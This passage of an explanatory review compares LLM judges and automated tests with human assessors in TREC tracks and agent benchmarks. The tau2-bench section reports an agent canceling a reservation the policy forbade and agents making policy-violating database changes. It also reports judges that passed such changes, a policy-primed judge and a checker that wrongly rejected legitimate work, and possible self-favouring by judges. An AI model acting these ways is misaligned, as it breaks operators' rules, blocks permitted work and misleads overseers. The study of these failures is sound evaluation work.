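The simple program beat both language models on DRAGUN, which Farzi and colleagues attribute to the track's different task. But Qwen2.5 scored higher than the program there, 0.36 to 0.27, on a version of tau that gives more weight to the top ranks. Even so, a judge that does well on one track can't be trusted to do as well on another.

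The RAGTIME figures are weak for a different reason. They mostly compare one LLM judge with another, because Llama 3.3 produced the official scores. Llama 3.1 agreed with the official rankings less well than Qwen2.5 on the other two tracks but better on RAGTIME. Farzi and colleagues find the RAGTIME result unsurprising because the official judge was also a Llama model.

RAG4Reports, a 2026 workshop, ran a competition for automatic judges on RAGTIME reports that people had assessed. The organizers' own judge reached a tau of 0.64 with the human ranking, which means it put about 18 percent of system pairs in the wrong order. The best entry reached 0.56, according to *UNH @ Rag4Reports* by Tran, McCarthy and colleagues. That entry used a small model that only checked whether the first document cited for each sentence supported the sentence. Ranking systems by the length of their reports gave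 a tau of 0.22.

Another of the team's judges wrote a five-item checklist for each topic. In development, it reached 0.67 against a ranking of reports by the facts they covered, but that ranking came largely from an LLM judge. Against the human ranking, it reached only 0.30. The drop shows that a team could easily pick the wrong judge by testing it against another judge. It doesn't prove that people and models disagree about content, because the human ranking gave a lot of weight to accurate citations, which the checklist ignored.

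Newer models may do better. TREC made Auto-Judge an official track in 2026, with submissions due on October 14 and the comparison with assessors scheduled for after the TREC conference.

One result from the 2026 RAG track gives reason for caution. For a set of 25 questions, assessors found that Irankhah and colleagues' answers covered 46 percent of the essential facts, while the automatic method put the figure at 8 percent. This gap would not harm the ranking if the automatic method lowered every system's score by about as much, but we can't tell whether it did from one team's scores.

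### People write the criteria, models apply them

Even the human judgments in recent TREC rounds depend partly on language models. In the 2025 RAG track, GPT-4.1 drafted a list of subtopics for each question and people edited it (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). Assessors then graded each passage by how many subtopics it covered.

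The reverse arrangement, in which people decide what a good answer contains and a model checks responses for it, fits Soboroff's exception. TREC's Million LLM track took this approach in 2025. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026) reports that NIST supplied reference answers for 37 of the 50 test questions, and GPT-5 graded responses from many language models against them.

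DRAGUN provides the best evidence for this design. Its organizers gave a judge the assessors' own rubrics, instructions like theirs, and examples of their grading. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) reports a tau of 0.87 with the human ranking of reports. Farzi and colleagues' judges, which worked without rubrics, reached 0.40 to 0.43 on the same track. The two studies differed in other ways, but the human rubrics probably explain much of the gap. On DRAGUN's other task, in which systems suggest questions for readers to ask, tau was 0.68.

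Researchers can use such a judge to score a new system without calling the assessors back, though the rubrics have the same blind spots as any other answer key.

### Correcting a model with a human sample

Organizers can also let a model judge everything and have people check a random sample. Suppose a system produces 1,000 answers and the model passes 70 percent of them. Assessors judge 100 at random. On those, the model passes 70 and the assessors pass 60, because they reject 12 that the model accepted and accept 2 that it rejected. The corrected estimate for all 1,000 answers is

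70 percent + (60 percent − 70 percent) = 60 percent.

The 100 human judgments alone would also have given 60 percent, but the corrected estimate is more precise because it adjusts for any difference between the shares the model passes in the full set and in the sample. The human judgments alone have a standard error of √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 100), or 4.9 points. The corrected estimate's standard error depends only on how much the differences between the human and model judgments vary. It is √((0.14 − 0.10²) ÷ 100), or 3.6 points, which is as precise as about 185 human judgments alone.

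This reduces assessors' work less than it may seem to, because organizers need a separate sample for each system. If they measured the model's leniency once and subtracted 10 points from every system's score, the ranking wouldn't change, and a system built around the LLM judge would keep its advantage. With 20 systems and 100 answers from each, assessors would have to make 2,000 judgments. Organizers could concentrate the judgments on the leading systems, where LLM judges are least reliable.

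### Filling gaps in the pool

A model could also judge only the documents that no assessor has read, so that a new system gets credit for finding the relevant ones. Researchers have done this for MS MARCO, whose answer keys each list one passage, and Soboroff reports that scores became more stable.

Most unread documents are not relevant, so a language model that wrongly accepts even a small share of them will add many errors. Voorhees and colleagues had assessors judge 3,842 previously unread TREC-8 documents, and only 158 were relevant. Faggioli and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 accepted 47 percent of the relevant documents and about 10 percent of the others in a balanced sample from the same collection. At those rates, it would have found about 75 of the 158 relevant documents and wrongly accepted about 350 others. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but a model that accepted just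 4 percent of the non-relevant documents would still add nearly as many errors as there were relevant documents to find.

Combining human and model judgments can also favor some systems over others. If the model is more lenient than the human assessors were, a new system gets an unfair advantage because the model judges more of its documents. Organizers can check for this by having the model judge anchor items that people have already judged.

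### Checking the assessors

Soboroff suggests having a model follow the assessor and look for mistakes. Conflicting verdicts on near-duplicate documents and appeals in the Legal Track show that assessors do make mistakes. A model that compares similar documents could catch many of them.

He warns against asking assessors whether they meant to choose the other answer, because people tend to trust a computer too much. A safer procedure is to send disputed documents to a second person who doesn't know what the model or the first assessor decided. A weak model would give that person a lot of work. GPT-3.5 disagreed with the assessors on 30 percent of the passages from 2021, so a second person would have had to read more than 3,200 of them. Organizers should also recheck some documents on which the model and the assessor agree, since checking only disagreements would miss the mistakes that both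 make.

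## What is lost when agents are scored by tests or model judges?

In search, a human assessor and a language model can grade the same passage by the same instructions. An agent's output may instead be a change to a large program, a folder of files or an altered database. Programs can test some of this, and a model can read a record of the rest. Researchers have compared these automatic verdicts with human verdicts on the same outputs in programming, office work, customer service and web browsing.

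### Code that passes its tests

*Research Update* (2025), by METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, describes a small comparison of test results with human review. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed all the developers' tests, which it had not seen, in 38 percent of runs. METR's staff examined 15 of the patches (proposed code changes) and judged that none was ready to merge.

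Four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't correctly do what the task asked. Apart from that last fault, problems were about as common in these four as in the 11 patches that had failed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix a patch that had passed, about a third of the time the original work took.

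Four patches are too few to estimate a rate. Even if half of all passing patches were ready to merge, a sample of four would have a 1 in 16 chance of containing none. The reviewers also knew that an agent had written the code, and they judged no human patches for comparison.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) corrects most of these weaknesses. (PRs, or pull requests, are the usual way to propose a patch.) The paper uses SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark OpenAI had abandoned two weeks earlier. Four active maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 patches that five models wrote for 95 problems. They didn't know who had written each patch, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them.

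METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 percent becomes an adjusted score of 50. On this scale, the automatic scores averaged 24 points higher than the maintainers' (standard error 2.7). METR's counts imply that the models passed the tests on about 56 percent of the problems, and that maintainers would have merged their patches for about 21 percent, or 31 percent after the adjustment.

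With only 47 human patches, their true acceptance rate could be between about 55 and 81 percent, and METR's margin of error leaves out this uncertainty. The gap would be about 18 or 30 points at those extremes, so there is a substantial gap whatever the exact adjustment. More seriously, the human patches had already been through review, while the agents had one attempt and no feedback. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards.

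Some of the rejected patches violated the project's conventions or were hard to read. Others failed to solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed plain errors as well as poor style. The reasons for rejection varied by model, and GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's recent models.

Scoring by tests instead of maintainers' verdicts could change how models rank. METR also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes successfully half the time. GPT-5 came second when scored by the tests, with 39 minutes to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50. Its horizon was only 2 minutes when scored by the maintainers, level with the oldest model, while Sonnet 4.5's was 8. These estimates are rough because the tasks covered a narrow range of lengths, but subtracting the same amount from every test score would not reproduce the maintainers'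 order.

The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. One maintainer judged all the pytest patches, so that figure may partly reflect one person's standards.

The tests seldom rejected valid patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. The sample was not random, and OpenAI found many overly strict tests when it audited problems that a strong model often failed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* attributes this strictness to programmers writing the tests to check one specific change.

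### Office work

The tasks in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark come from 44 occupations and take an expert about seven hours on average. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had people from the relevant occupation compare models' work with a professional's on 220 of the tasks. The files were unlabeled, though Grok's work sometimes included its name. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model, each taking over an hour. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6 percent of them.

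OpenAI also trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. A verdict for the model's work counted as 1, a verdict for the professional's as 0 and a tie as 0.5. Agreement between two verdicts was 1 minus the difference between these values. It averaged 70.8 percent between two experts and 65.7 percent between the grader and an expert.

Two judges who each chose between the two deliverables by coin toss would agree 50 percent of the time. The grader's agreement with experts exceeded that baseline by about three-quarters as much as a second expert's did, although its raw agreement rate was nearly as high.

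The grader also agreed less with experts when judging work by OpenAI's more capable models. The average does not show this bias, which matters for rankings. Search researchers had worried about this kind of circularity. More comparisons would not remove the bias, and Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts.

Few others can afford them. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs the same 220 tasks and has models compare the results. According to the wiki article *GDPval-AA v2* on systems-analysis.ru, the company began with Gemini 3 Pro as the only judge and moved to a panel of three models in June 2026. In the current procedure, described in the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a program converts the submitted files to text and images, one of the three judges picks the better of two submissions, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the verdicts into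 ratings.

When the panel was introduced, Claude Fable 5 was rated 1818 on a scale that put the professionals' work at about 1000. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 818 points means winning about 99 percent of comparisons. Yet human assessors on the Remote Labor Index found Fable 5's work at least as good as a professional's on only 15.8 percent of projects. Those projects are very different and probably much harder for models, so the two figures don't contradict each other. But experts would have to judge a sample of the GDPval submissions to show how much of the 99 percent reflects the quality of the work and how much reflects the judges' preferences.

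On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page in late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with 1866 and Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked third with 1856, each with a margin of error of about 26 points. These margins don't account for any bias the judges share, or for any favoritism by Claude Opus 5, which is one of the judges.

### A forbidden cancellation

In tau2-bench, an agent plays a customer service representative for an airline or a shop. It talks to a simulated customer and can change a database, but must follow a written policy. In native scoring, the benchmark's own program compares the database and the agent's actions with a correct solution. A company whose agent serves real customers has no such solution, and may have a model read the transcript instead.

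*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared the two approaches on 2,160 episodes. In one episode, the agent canceled a reservation at the customer's request, although the policy did not allow it to. Native scoring failed the episode because the database had changed, while the model judge passed it.

Two people, Im and a colleague, independently labeled 120 episodes, without seeing any automatic verdict. They answered three questions about each:

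- Did the agent handle the customer's request correctly?
- Did it follow the policy?
- Did it change data only when it should have?

The two annotators agreed on 84 percent of episodes for the request and 75 percent for changes to data, but on only 65 percent for the policy. They then met and decided that an episode complied with the policy if its final state did, even if the agent had corrected mistakes along the way. When they judged the episodes again, they agreed on policy for 74 percent. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.31, because both now answered "compliant" more often and so would have agreed more by chance. They resolved the remaining disagreements in a final meeting.

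The table shows how often each evaluator matched the final labels, with episodes weighted to represent all 2,160. The write check is a simple program that compares whether the task called for a database change with whether one occurred. The last two columns are unweighted counts from the 120 labeled episodes.

| Evaluator | Request handled | Right decision on data | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
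|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 81.8% | 75.8% | 0 | 9 |
| Write check | 76.6% | 70.8% | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 67.3% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58.0% | 55.7% | 0 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 58.1% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 61.5% | 59.8% | 11 | 0 |

As a judge, GPT-4.1-mini was hardly better than a rule that passes everything, which would have matched 57 percent of the labels on requests and 56 percent on data. The same model had also played the agent in half of the episodes. In the main experiment, where long transcripts were shortened, the judge gave the same verdict twice on 98 percent of episodes, so its mistakes were consistent. It passed 92 percent of the episodes that native scoring marked as failures.

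GPT-5.6 Sol was a much better judge, but giving it the policy made it reject most of the correct episodes. The sample had only 11 forbidden changes, so the true rate at which it misses them is uncertain.

Native scoring seems to agree with people about as often as they agree with each other, but this comparison makes native scoring look better than it should. The final labels always matched the judgment of at least one of the two people, so the two matched the final labels an average of 92 percent of the time on requests and 88 percent on data. Those figures are somewhat too high because the same two people decided the final labels. A fair benchmark for native scoring lies between these figures and the rate at which the two people agreed with each other.

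In the main experiment, none of the four evaluators scored above 69 percent on judging policy compliance, which is the score for always answering "compliant". An agent can also break the rules and still reach the right result. Im cites a study by Rabinovich and colleagues, who found that 8 to 17 percent of the changes agents made in the airline tasks violated the policy even when the final database was correct.

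### A lead that depends on the question

Judges can also disagree about how much better one agent is than another. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of two web agents, one based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, attempting the same 300 tasks. Three models judged each recording under two rules.

Suppose an agent has to buy a particular printer, and the last screenshot shows a thank-you message for an order without naming the product. Under the prediction rule, the judge decides whether the agent probably succeeded, so it may well answer yes. Under the certification rule, the judge answers yes only if the record supports success, so here it would answer no, because nothing confirms that the agent bought the right printer.

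| Judge | Screenshots | Claude's lead, prediction | Claude's lead, certification | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | last one | 8.3 | 1.3 | 7.0 (3.7 to 10.5) |
| Astra | up to three | 7.0 | 3.3 | 3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | last one | 6.0 | 4.8 | 1.2 (−2.3 to 4.8) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | up to three | 7.2 | 3.8 | 3.3 (0.2 to 6.7) |
| Kimi K2.5 | last one | 9.5 | 7.5 | 2.0 (−1.2 to 5.3) |

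The leads are in percentage points. Claude stayed ahead in every row, but with Astra and one screenshot, most of its lead disappeared under the stricter rule. For Sonnet and Kimi with one screenshot, the reduction could be due to chance.

When Wang and colleagues let Astra answer "unresolved", it did so for 23 percent of Claude's recordings and 13 percent of Qwen's. Astra found proof of success about equally often for both agents, but found proof of failure less often for Claude. A certification score counts an unproven success as a failure, which lowers the score of whichever agent has more unresolved recordings.

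The recordings come from AgentRewardBench, where experts had already labeled each attempt. Claude led by 10.7 points on the experts' labels, but by only 0.7 when scored by the original benchmarks' own programs. An improvement that people would consider substantial would therefore barely show on the automatic leaderboard. Im notes that AgentRewardBench found that rule-based programs under-report success. This is a reason to trust the experts more, but it doesn't explain why Claude lost more credit than Qwen.

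Astra's strict verdicts put Qwen's success rate 6.5 points below the programs' figure and Claude's 5.8 points below. Because these errors nearly canceled, the gap between the two agents was off by only 0.7 points. Wang and colleagues then corrected each agent's score separately, using labels from other tasks. Both scores became more accurate, but one was now too high and the other too low, so the error in the gap grew to 6.9 points.

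They recommend correcting the lead itself with a random human sample, as organizers can do for a single system's score. People label both agents' attempts on each sampled task:

estimated lead = lead in the labeled sample + β × (judge's lead on all tasks − judge's lead on the sample).

Suppose human labels on 50 tasks give one agent an 8-point lead over another. The model judge gives it a 12-point lead on those 50 tasks but only a 9-point lead on all 300, so the sample probably favored the leader. With β = 0.5, the corrected estimate is 8 + 0.5 × (9 − 12) = 6.5 points. The coefficient β comes from a regression on the labeled tasks and is large when the judge's verdicts correlate with people's from task to task. In repeated trials with 50 labeled pairs, this method was more accurate than using the human labels alone.

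### Judges that inspect the result

Some of the web judges' mistakes came from missing evidence. One task was to choose the product in the second row and second column of a page. Claude clicked it, while Qwen clicked the second product in the first row. The record didn't show where each product was on the page, so Astra passed both agents under the prediction rule and neither under the certification rule. Once Wang and colleagues added the products' positions, Astra passed only Claude under both rules.

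Alternatively, the judge can look for such evidence itself. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that carry out checks before deciding. Such a judge might open the files an agent produced, query a database, run the code or look up a disputed fact. It can follow a fixed list of checks or choose the next one based on what it has found. Asking the same model several times and taking a vote doesn't make it this kind of judge, since that adds no new evidence or scrutiny.

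Judges that can open files can catch failures that a transcript hides. A transcript may end with "I have updated the spreadsheet" when the file is empty, and only someone who opens the file will notice. There is still little direct evidence that these judges are better. You et al. compared five of them on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. Those benchmarks mostly test whether a judge prefers the same answers as people do, which gives it little chance to benefit from opening files, so they call for tests designed to evaluate such judges.

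In Wang and colleagues' examples, the right piece of evidence corrected the verdict, but in some further experiments judges still misused the evidence they had. On tau2-bench, GPT-4.1-mini approved forbidden changes even though it had the policy and a full transcript listing every change to the database, so looking at the database itself would probably not have helped. The write check did better because someone had specified beforehand which tasks called for a change.

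Tools can also give a model judge incomplete evidence. Im tested a safeguard in which a model checked each change before the agent made it. To save space, the program showed the checking model only the first 800 characters of each message. In one episode an order's status appeared at character 950, so the checker could not confirm it and rejected a legitimate change five times. OpenAI's grader for office work could run Python but lacked internet access and some fonts, and OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because of such limits.

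### What automatic scoring misses

Program scores come closest to human judgments when someone has written down the required result in advance. Native scoring on tau2-bench had most of the information it needed to decide whether an agent had handled a request, and it nearly matched the human labelers' judgments. Such agreement isn't guaranteed, since the web benchmarks also used programs to check success and their scores still hid most of the lead that experts saw.

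When choosing the better of two office documents, model judges agreed with experts almost as often as experts agreed with each other, at least when the documents came from other companies' models. But the experts often disagreed, so a judge can come close to their rate of agreement without being very accurate.

Tests miss whatever their writers did not think to check. In METR's studies, this included readability, documentation and damage to other parts of a program. Judges reading transcripts tend to miss harmful actions in otherwise smooth conversations, and details that the record leaves out. Human labelers agreed so little about policy compliance that a low score for an automatic evaluator may reflect an unclear question as much as a poor evaluator.

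Some benchmark developers now try to cover more of these qualities. FrontierCode 2.0 is meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge an agent's code. According to Artificial Analysis, it combines tests with a checklist that a model applies, and code that fails any essential check scores zero. The company also changed its version of a legal benchmark after lawyers' preferences showed how much invented facts mattered to them. A document now scores zero if a model finds a serious invention in it, even if it meets every item on the checklist. Both changes address faults that people had already noticed, but the stricter standards may still differ from the maintainers' or lawyers' own. Finding out would take another blind comparison like METR's, with newer agents and enough human patches to measure how often maintainers reject each other's work.
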